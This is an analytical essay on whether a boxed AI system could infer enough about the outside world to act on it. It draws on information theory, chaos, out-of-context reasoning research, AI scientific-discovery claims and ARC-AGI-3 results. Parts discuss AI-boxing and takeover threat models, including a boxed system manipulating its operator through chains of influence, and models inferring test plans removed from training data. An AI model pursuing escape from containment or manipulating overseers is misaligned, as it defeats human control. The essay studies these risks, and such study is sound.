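Suppose a system is considering a million equally likely hypotheses. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of those remaining, so 20 answers are enough to single out one hypothesis, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Usually nobody gets to choose the questions. If each clue always fits the true hypothesis but also fits half of the false ones by chance, about one false hypothesis will remain after 20 clues, and the true one will have a probability of about 51 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent takes about 27 clues.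 Both numbers are tiny compared with four million bits.

But only relevant bits count. A webcam picture may take up megabytes, and nearly all of them describe the apple's skin and the wallpaper behind it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D,

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(D | A) / P(D | B).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the data. If both predicted the data equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however much more thought the system gives the question. This is called underdetermination, where two different worlds would have produced exactly the same data.

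Video from a single camera, for example, can leave the scale of a scene undetermined. A video might show an apple 8 cm wide falling with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. If everything in the scene were twice as large and twice as far away, and gravity were twice as strong, an ideal pinhole camera would record the same frames, pixel for pixel. The likelihood ratio between the two worlds is therefore 1. A viewer who already knows how big apples are can tell the worlds apart, but that knowledge doesn't come from the video.

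The law of gravity is similarly hard to infer. Under Newton's law, the pull on an object grows as it falls, but over a one-metre drop it grows by only about three parts in ten million. A webcam can't detect such a small change, so the frames barely favour Newton's law over a constant downward pull, let alone Einstein's over Newton's.

Yudkowsky could reply that he only said the reasoner would have thought of general relativity. His standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in the program, then applies Bayes' rule. No actual computer can carry it out in full. Under this method, general relativity is on the list before the first frame arrives, along with everything else computable. But if its program is 100 bits longer than a rival's and both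 predict the frames equally well, its odds against the rival stay at 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ however many such frames the camera records. A system would need a reason to give the theory better odds before building something based on it.

### The perfectly sealed agent

Suppose that nothing outside the box has ever affected the data that reaches the program inside. That data is then equally likely whatever the outside world is like, so the likelihood ratio between any two possible outside worlds is 1. If the program initially assigns a 1 per cent chance to a power cut on Friday, it will still assign 1 per cent however long it reasons. It can suspect that there is an outside, and even guess correctly what is there, but it cannot find out whether the guess is right.

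Real programs are never quite this isolated, because people wrote them. Even a chess program contains the rules of a game that people invented. A sufficiently good reasoner might learn a little about its makers from those rules, but it wouldn't learn specific facts such as what the electricity company plans to do on Friday.

Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, let Y be data that depends on X, and let Z be anything a system calculates from Y alone. Then

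I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose it is a coin toss whether the power cut will happen, and an engineer who is right nine times out of ten says that it will. The engineer's statement is worth about 0.53 bits. The system can copy it a thousand times or write a long essay about it, and will still have at most 0.53 bits about the power cut. Ten equally reliable engineers who made up their minds independently would come close to settling the matter.

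The inequality limits what the data could reveal to a perfect reasoner, and real reasoners are far from perfect, so it doesn't settle the dispute in the sceptics' favour. The printed numbers in a sudoku already fix the whole solution, so the completed grid contains no new information, but someone still has to solve it. Thinking can likewise be extremely useful to a reasoner with limited time, even when it adds no information about the source. Yudkowsky and the sceptics therefore disagree about how much in ordinary data resembles an unsolved sudoku, and how much of the information a boxed system would need is missing altogether.

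### Forecasts and chaos

Facts about the future often belong to the second group, because small errors grow, as Landgrebe and Smith argued. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has made the most careful attempt to apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) claims that some skills have a low ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise.

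AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* uses the example of a ball bouncing at constant speed between three round discs on a frictionless table. Each disc has a radius of 2 cm and is at least 5 cm from the others. Two balls on nearly identical paths strike the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, so they bounce off at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disc, the gap between them has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2, or 5. After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, and one ball may hit a disc that the other misses.

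The general formula follows from the same reasoning. If an error starts at size δ and grows at rate λ, its size after time t is δe^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error anyone can tolerate, which happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The logarithm is bad news for anyone hoping to see further by measuring better. In the pinball example λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. With a tolerated error of 2 cm, the formula gives these limits:

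| Initial error | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement adds only 4.3 bounces. For any process of this kind, such an improvement adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. The table can't continue much further because, under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

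The extra warning gained from finer measurement depends heavily on λ, the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, which doc.surf's *Chaos theory* puts at about a millisecond for chaotic electrical circuits and 4 to 5 million years for the inner solar system. Measuring a thousand times more finely adds about 7 milliseconds of warning for the circuits and roughly 30 million years for the inner solar system, where a sealed system with a good almanac can predict next century's eclipses.

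A system can also be less predictable than the formula implies. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes a paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who proposed that in some fluids with motion on many scales, no reduction in the initial error can extend the forecast beyond a fixed time. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster than larger ones. If the first thousandfold reduction in error extended the forecast by five days, the second by two and a half, and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed ten days.

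Chaos rules out one popular picture of how a boxed AI could cause a catastrophe. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts describes a system that says something to its operator, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and so on through a chain of events too subtle for humans to follow, until someone has built the factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this sort of plan ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. It adds that chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so the chaotic aspects of even a physically perfect copy of a person's brain would soon stop matching the original. This makes it harder for a system to plan a conversation by rehearsing it on a simulated listener.

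But most plans don't require such long chains. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would apply equally to people, who live among chaotic processes they can't predict and still build dams and win wars. To show that chaos would stop an AI, one would have to show that every route to its goal passes through something it can neither predict, avoid nor control. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument doesn't establish this either.

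AI Impacts raises part of this objection itself. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a predictable ramp, so they rarely need to know where it would go after 12 bounces. AI Impacts also suggests that people may be controllable even if they are unpredictable, as long as the controller can keep correcting them faster than the errors grow. A fully sealed system can't make those corrections, but one that is talking to someone gets a new observation with every reply.

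### What better weather forecasts needed

Recent work has challenged a standard example of a chaotic limit, meteorologists' long-held estimate that detailed weather forecasts are possible only about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the weather in six-hour steps. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. After many rounds of adjustment, the error at ten days was 86 per cent lower on average, and a subset of the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

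The method finds the right starting conditions by using the weather that followed, which a forecaster doesn't have, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can forecast next month's weather. The result suggests that such starting conditions exist, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could identify them in time. A boxed system with an excellent model of the atmosphere would face the same difficulty.

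The improvement is also hard to interpret. When the researchers gave GraphCast's adjusted starting conditions to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so some of the adjustments had evidently been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting conditions alone and made small corrections to GraphCast instead, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Mixtures of the two corrections worked about equally well. The same weather record is therefore compatible with errors in the starting conditions, errors in the model, or many combinations of the two.

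They made some progress by using a test that could distinguish between the explanations. If a change to the starting conditions really describes the atmosphere better, it should help other models as well, so they accepted a change only when it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast along with GraphCast's. This narrowed the gap between the two networks' average error reductions from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. The result is encouraging for a system with limited data, because using the existing data in a new way may be enough to decide between two explanations that had fit equally well.

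### Reading between the documents

A language model is in a much better position than the astronomers in Yudkowsky's story. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, which at about four bytes per token is roughly a hundred million times as much data as one of the alien grids. People have also already done much of the interpretation. The text includes tide tables, accident reports, clinical trials and physics textbooks, so the model does not have to infer gravity from a falling apple.

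Training text records only what people noticed and wrote down before some cutoff date. A model trained on text up to June, for example, won't have seen July's maintenance schedule. But the text also implies a great deal that no single document states, and researchers have tested how much of this a model can infer.

Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk by the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes the basic experiment. If a prompt contains "A implies B" and "A", a model can easily conclude B. Now put the two statements in separate training documents, and later ask about B with neither of them in the prompt. The model has to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning, because the premises lie outside the context window. (The term has nothing to do with Banks's outside-context problem.)

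In an early experiment, Evans's group made up a company, Latent AI, with a chatbot called Pangolin that always answers in German. They fine-tuned models on these facts, which means training a finished model a little further on new material, and then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The models failed until the researchers trained them on about 300 rewordings of each fact. The models then did well when they needed only one fact, but much worse, though still better than chance, when they had to connect the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to German.

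Some inferences failed completely. Models trained on the statement that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, directed a film called "A Journey Through Time" failed to produce her name when asked who had directed "A Journey Through Time". They gave her name no more probability than a random name from the same dataset, and a model with 175 billion parameters did no better than one with a few hundred million. Evans's group named this the reversal curse. The training data contained the information, but the models failed to make the inference.

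In 2024, Johannes Treutlein, Evans and colleagues published much stronger results in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on nothing but the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then name the city as Paris when asked, and use this to answer further questions about it. The distances were sufficient because one puts the city on a circle around a known place, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules one out. The training process combined these distances from separate documents, none of which named Paris as the answer.

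Other models in the study were given only the results of individual coin flips and could then report whether the coin was biased. Others were given only pairs of inputs and outputs and could then define the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, however, especially for smaller models and complicated structures.

Later work extended this result and found some of its limits. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that were never described as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-takers. However, Mikita Balesni and colleagues found that models generally couldn't answer two-step questions by combining two invented facts from separate documents without writing out their reasoning. The models did better when one of the two was a real fact they had learned well in their original training.

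These failures matter less when a model can write out its reasoning, as current ones usually do, because it can write down both facts and then combine them. It still has to recall the right facts first. Evans pointed out that this affects safety, because developers may remove documents about dangerous weapons, or about how they plan to test a model, but leave in enough related material for the model to infer what was removed. The same applies to a boxed model, so listing the statements in its training data is not enough to establish what it knows about the outside world.

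### Orbits without gravity

A model can also extract everything it needs for prediction and still miss the explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could repeat the step from Johannes Kepler to Isaac Newton. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Newton explained those paths by a force that depends on mass and distance, which also explains falling apples and tides.

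The network learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately. The researchers then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the network a small amount of information about a new task and watched how it extrapolated, expecting this to reveal the assumptions it was using. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have extrapolated towards the correct forces. Instead, when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they got what they describe as "a nonsensical force law".

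More data of the same kind apparently doesn't solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the forces failed to appear in the network's internal states even after training on as many as 20 billion tokens. The orbits did contain information about the forces, since three successive positions of a planet give an estimate of its acceleration, and Newton's second law relates acceleration to force. But the training task didn't reward the network for learning the forces, because a good description of Kepler's ellipses predicts the next position as well as Newton's laws do.

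Newton chose among explanations that fit the data equally well partly by requiring one law to cover both the Moon and the apple, and partly by preferring simple laws. *From Kepler to Newton* likewise tries to settle such choices with inductive biases, which are a learning method's preferences among equally well-fitting explanations.

The difference would matter if the situation changed. A spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its elliptical orbit, and a model that has learned only ellipses has no basis for predicting where it will go. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their probe also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same mechanics. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply understanding. It is weaker evidence about what a boxed language model could infer, because this network was trained only on orbits, while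 a language model's training text includes Newton's laws.

### Bacteria and borrowed tails

Two recent claims of scientific discovery show how hard it is to tell whether a system inferred something or had already received it. In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a team of agents that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. Certain pieces of DNA move between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The question was why the same pieces turn up in many species when the viruses involved usually infect only a narrow range of bacteria.

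Over about a decade, Penadés's group had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. Early reports treated the result as an independent discovery because the group hadn't published the answer.

*New Scientist* then reported that the group had published a closely related paper in 2023, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and that the co-scientist had received it. The researchers believed at the time that the tails had to come from viruses in the same cell. The co-scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not apply this restriction. Penadés said that the pieces of the answer had all been published separately and that the system put them together.

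That makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't mean the system merely copied the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2023 paper and the wording of the question left 16 reasonable explanations (nobody has measured the real number). Choosing the right one would take four more bits of information, which general knowledge of viruses could plausibly supply. The co-scientist could also search the web, so it wasn't in a box. A sealed system holding the same papers might have made the same suggestion, but it couldn't have confirmed it, because the evidence came from Penadés's laboratory.

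### An enzyme in a database

The second case is more recent and still in dispute. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

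According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours on a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, narrowing the candidates by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 bits. One agent noticed a row of short repeated sequences next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that scientists already knew of the enzyme. But Claude seemed to be the first to recognise that the repeats and the second gene's unknown protein were parts of a larger system. Anthropic named the system ART, but nobody yet knows what it does. Other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them.

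This may not be a clean example of inference from stored data. The repeats were already in the database, and the agents found them by looking at more sequences than a person would have patience for. But within days a biologist in Copenhagen questioned this account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work.

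Cumhuriyet's Turkish summary, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, gives more of both sides. The biologist, Mestre, says his team has studied this enzyme system for four years, has regularly used Anthropic's models for three, and has made important findings. The team hasn't published any of this work. Mestre wants to know whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from his group's material, and he worries that the company may train future models on that material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such records.

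The discovery doesn't show which account is right, because we would expect Claude to notice the repeats under either one. Anthropic's training records would provide direct evidence that could settle the question, and so would a new run with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team began using Claude. There is already some reason to think the sequences were sufficient, since Mestre's group apparently recognised the system before Claude did, and Hindustan Times reports that a team at Stanford independently described a comparable one.

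Whether Anthropic or Mestre is right makes little difference for a boxed system. The information was in the database, and if Mestre's suspicion is correct, some of it was also in what the model had learned during training. Either way, a sealed computer with the same model and a copy of the database could presumably have done the same search. But it couldn't have found out what the enzyme system does unless the sequences contain that answer too.

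## Can AI systems solve problems of a kind they have not met before?

The agents that searched the DNA database had some help from earlier science, because biologists had already learned from CRISPR that short repeats next to a gene can be meaningful. The language model in the club room would have no such precedent if the generator began to fail in a way no engineer had described. On this reading of "context", the sceptics claim that a system can't go beyond what its developers built or trained it to do.

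### Finding the light switch

Roitblat bases his version of this claim on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, drew in 1973. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a starting position, a goal, a set of possible moves and a definite test for whether a solution works. Protecting Venice from the sea has almost none of these, since people first have to decide whether to raise the city, put barriers across the entrances to the lagoon or cut carbon emissions. Roitblat warns that when people restructure such a problem for a computer, the computer's solution may not solve the original one.

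He puts most weight on insight problems, where the solver can't tell whether each step brings the answer any closer. One example is a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The solver has to work out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can exactly cover the remaining 62 squares. Even the complete board can be covered in over 12 million ways, too many for a person to try one by one. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. The same reasoning applies to larger boards. If the board were uncoloured, the solver would have to think of colouring the squares.

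Roitblat borrows a comparison from Craig Kaplan and Simon, in which someone looking for a diamond in a huge dark room can grope along the floor or look for the light switch. In Roitblat's view, current models can use either approach if their designers built it in, but can't change from one to the other. They can repeat the checkerboard solution because it is all over the web, but they could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knows.

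That prediction may already have failed. OpenAI (2026) says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its language model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network, you can find closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, because each edge belongs to two faces.

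If OpenAI is right, the model can't have copied the proof from the web. Roitblat could answer that the proof took persistence, not insight, and this would be hard to refute because he gives no independent test for insight. A better reply would be that mathematicians had already posed the question in exact terms. They had defined the networks and the loops, and they had rules for what counts as a proof.

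So the conjecture mainly tests whether a system can solve a new problem in terms that someone else has supplied. Noticing that the current terms don't fit the problem and finding the right ones take other abilities. A technician who mistakes the generator's fault for a fuel problem may do every fuel check correctly, but she will fix the generator only if she notices that no fuel problem explains the readings and then thinks of something else that could.

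### Goals that outlive a theory

In a related argument from 2023, the writer Sarah Constantin said that to pursue a goal for long, an agent has to keep that goal even when its basic picture of the world changes. She thought nobody knew how to build a machine that could do this, and she expected general AI that acts as an agent to be more than ten years away.

In the 1780s, for example, many chemists believed that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. If a program from that time had the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible inside a house, its goal would no longer refer to anything once it learned that there is no such fluid. A person who learned the same thing would still close the windows, because they wanted a warm house.

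Constantin's argument works well against a program whose goal is a quantity in a fixed model, but less well against a language-model agent whose operator types "keep the house warm", since those words don't depend on any theory of heat. The agent could still misread them after a big enough change in its beliefs. That isn't reassuring, because an agent that misreads its goal may be just as good at getting past obstacles.

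### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A test of novelty has to separate learning from preparation. This was the purpose of Chollet's 2019 definition, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. Simplified, one task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

weighted by how much skill the system reaches and how much that skill matters. Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test departs from the practice.

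Suppose two chess players reach the same standard, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, unless she already knew the openings. A program that looks up every answer in a table written by its designer scores zero, however well it plays, because nothing in the test is new to it. Chollet also wanted the test to be new to the developers, so that they couldn't build the solution into the system. Piekniewski's "known unknowns" would therefore not count as new.

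Chollet's first test of this kind, now called ARC-AGI-1, used coloured grids. The test-taker saw a few pairs of grids, worked out the rule that turned the first of each pair into the second, and applied it to another grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, used more complicated rules. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

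Those scores may overstate how well models handle novelty. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that it believes developers' training had already densely covered the space of possible puzzles, whether on purpose or not. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation's evidence includes a case in which the prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use.

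### A game without instructions

The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player acts by pressing one of five keys, pressing an undo key or clicking on any cell, though some games allow only some of these actions. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, and AI systems learn from their prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win.

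The designers kept letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. The games use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, some shapes are symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some things act on purpose. To check that two games differed, the designers looked for one program that could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. Twenty-five games are public, and the other 110 are private and deliberately unlike them.

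For each game, the foundation recruited ten members of the public to play it without training, and kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a strong but not exceptional human took h actions to finish a level and the AI took a, the level's score is

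S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent, though in practice the foundation stops a run at five times the human median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 a weight of 5/15. The game's score cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels completed.

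Suppose an AI finishes the first three levels of a five-level game. It takes as many actions as the human on level 1, twice as many on level 2 and four times as many on level 3. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11 per cent, although it finished more than half the levels. A model with a very low score may therefore still have finished some levels. For example, a model that matched the human on level 1 of one game in thirteen, and finished nothing else, would average about 0.5 per cent.

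The best models were roughly at that level in the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent in the revised results of April. According to The Decoder, the record before Opus 5 was 7.8 per cent, set by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for it.

| Model | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 revision | 0.50% |
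| GPT-5.6 Sol | before 24 July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's actions back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps the notes the model writes from one request to the next but discards the model's hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

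The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons before it answers. Comparing equal settings makes the effect of memory clearer:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra scored nearly as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. Its losses under the Standard harness therefore probably came mostly from missing memory, rather than from an inability to work out an unfamiliar game. Under that harness, Astra was like a person who works out part of a puzzle, keeps only a short note, and has to reconstruct the reasoning before every move.

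OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July, when it roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by retaining the model's reasoning and turning on the condensing. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past level 1 on the official leaderboard. Forgetting, as well as failure to learn, therefore probably contributed to some of the earlier low scores.

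ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to decide for itself what to write down, so it still considers the Standard harness a fair test. That harness is also better for comparing companies. The 99.9 per cent figure seems more relevant to the dispute about boxes, because whoever runs a boxed system will presumably run it with the memory its makers designed, and that memory needs no connection to the outside.

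A harness can contain the solution, which would be a case of what Roitblat calls anthropogenic debt. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. In a variant of a different game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but in yet another game the model scored 0 with or without it. ARC Prize keeps harnesses designed for the games off its official leaderboard. The Provider Adapter, however, only manages the conversation, according to ARC Prize's description, so it can't give Astra information about what a lever does.

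Chollet's definition gives a sceptic better grounds for complaint, because the score counts only actions in the game, which are one kind of experience. It leaves out everything the model learned in training and any reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, but that doesn't make it a more efficient learner overall. ARC Prize's test of Astra on 55 of the private games cost about 26,000 dollars under the Standard harness, or about 475 dollars per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars per game attempted, before bonuses. How much training, reasoning and money a system needs matters when comparing minds, but it matters less when asking what a boxed system can do, because that system would already have its training.

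### Wrong theories

The failures of earlier models are more informative than their scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used AI coding agents to compare 160 recorded games with written solutions, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent.

Both models often saw what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and reproduce the target picture. Both models also kept mistaking unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as *Breakout*, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and spent its moves testing rules that didn't apply. Treating a new problem as the nearest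 familiar one is fairly close to what the sceptics predict.

Opus finished level 1 of a game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win anyway, and winning removed its reason to revise the theory. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

GPT-5.5 had the opposite trouble. In a game about mirrored movement it described the mirror effect correctly, then went on to consider *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. It was willing enough to give up a theory, but it also gave up the right one. (ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to see its reasoning, so its official run may have differed in detail.)

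Astra did much better at finding terms. In one game, which gave it only coloured cells, it described the scene in its own shorthand for the direction of a hub, the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or retract them. The *Desystemize* essay argues that a system working from other people's data can't choose its own states. Astra's shorthand is a stronger counterexample than Othello-GPT, because Astra had to decide which patches of colour were parts of the same thing and which of their properties were worth recording.

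Some evidence also suggests that Astra revised those terms. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. For a maze, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then a model of the patrols that moved through the maze. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen, a direct way to detect errors in a model of the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs as the joint performance of Astra and its programs.

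It is hard to tell from Astra's near-perfect score how well it notices a failed theory, because a player whose first theory is correct never has to abandon it. A better test would let the player win the early levels with a false theory, as Opus did by accident, and measure how long the player keeps the theory after it stops working.

### Was it really new to Astra?

Roitblat would object to all such inferences. He argues that a correct answer never shows how a system found it, just as an empty cookie jar doesn't show who took the cookies. He describes how people could cheat on ARC-AGI-1 by generating every grid pattern that fits the test's constraints and labeling each one with its rule, so that a model would only have to report the label.

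He is right that success doesn't prove which method a system used, but by Bayes' rule it can still be evidence if it is more likely under one method than another. A system that relies on stored answers should do well on games like those it has stored and badly on games made to be different, while a system that learns rules should do reasonably well on both. Success on the private games therefore favours learning. The labelling scheme is also less practical than it sounds. A grid of only 10 by 10 cells in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. Even after ruling out most of them, people could label only a sample, and the model would still have to generalise from it.

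A milder version of the objection is more plausible. A developer could have trained Astra on many invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, as the foundation thinks happened with the earlier grids. ARC Prize's account of Astra's results doesn't cover what OpenAI trained it on. The private games make simple memorisation unlikely, but practice on thousands of other puzzle games could have taught Astra general habits, such as pressing each key once and watching what moves. People learn such habits from games too. How much this weakens the result depends on how well the habits carry over to problems that aren't games.

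### What the games supply

Compared with a well-structured problem as Simon defines it, ARC-AGI-3 leaves the player to infer the goal and decide how to describe the position. But the designers supply the list of moves, and the game signals a solution by ending the level. The harness also passes on everything needed to solve the game, so the player never has to realise that a clue lies outside what it is shown, as an engineer reading a generator's dials might when she smells burning.

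ARC Prize makes a similar reservation, noting that the games follow fixed rules, involve no chance and have a definite end. It regards Astra's result as real progress in generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

The games are also less strange than they look, because every ARC-AGI-3 game combines concepts that ordinary people already have, whereas Banks's islanders had no concept of a steamship. The foundation used only games that some of its human testers could finish, so the results provide no evidence about problems beyond human understanding. These limits do little to help the sceptical argument, though, because its third premise concerns problems such as raising money and finding allies, which people solve with ordinary concepts.

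The definite end matters more. When Opus clicked on the targets and the level didn't finish, it at least had a sign that something was wrong. Many problems give no such sign. The neural network that learned planetary orbits was working with a nonsensical law of force, and its excellent predictions gave no hint of this. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation itself named exact feedback as one of two conditions under which current reasoning models can automate a field. The other was that the model already knows enough about the subject. (It added that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way, which seems too generous to anyone who has tried to reason about organic chemistry without knowing any.)

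In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, scored a set of mostly software tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Tasks earned points for features such as a novel situation, a resource the agent could use up, or a need to coordinate in real time. Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than on less messy ones that take people equally long. But performance had improved over the years at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the less messy half. None of the tasks scored above 8, and Kwa's group thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

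Kirgis and colleagues tried agents on work of that sort in July 2026. They gave the agents research questions that other scientists had worked on but not yet published, so the answers couldn't be looked up. The agents did the engineering, but the scientists rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and people may be too harsh when they judge someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the agents could run a whole project without producing research that specialists would accept, and nothing stopped them from continuing after a mistake, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 can't move on until they get it right.

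## What changes when a system gets tools and outside information?

An agent can recover from a mistake made early in a project if a later action returns a result that contradicts the mistake. A language model gets such results through tools. Tools can also supply facts missing from its training text, and some let it change things outside its own computer.

### The tool-use loop

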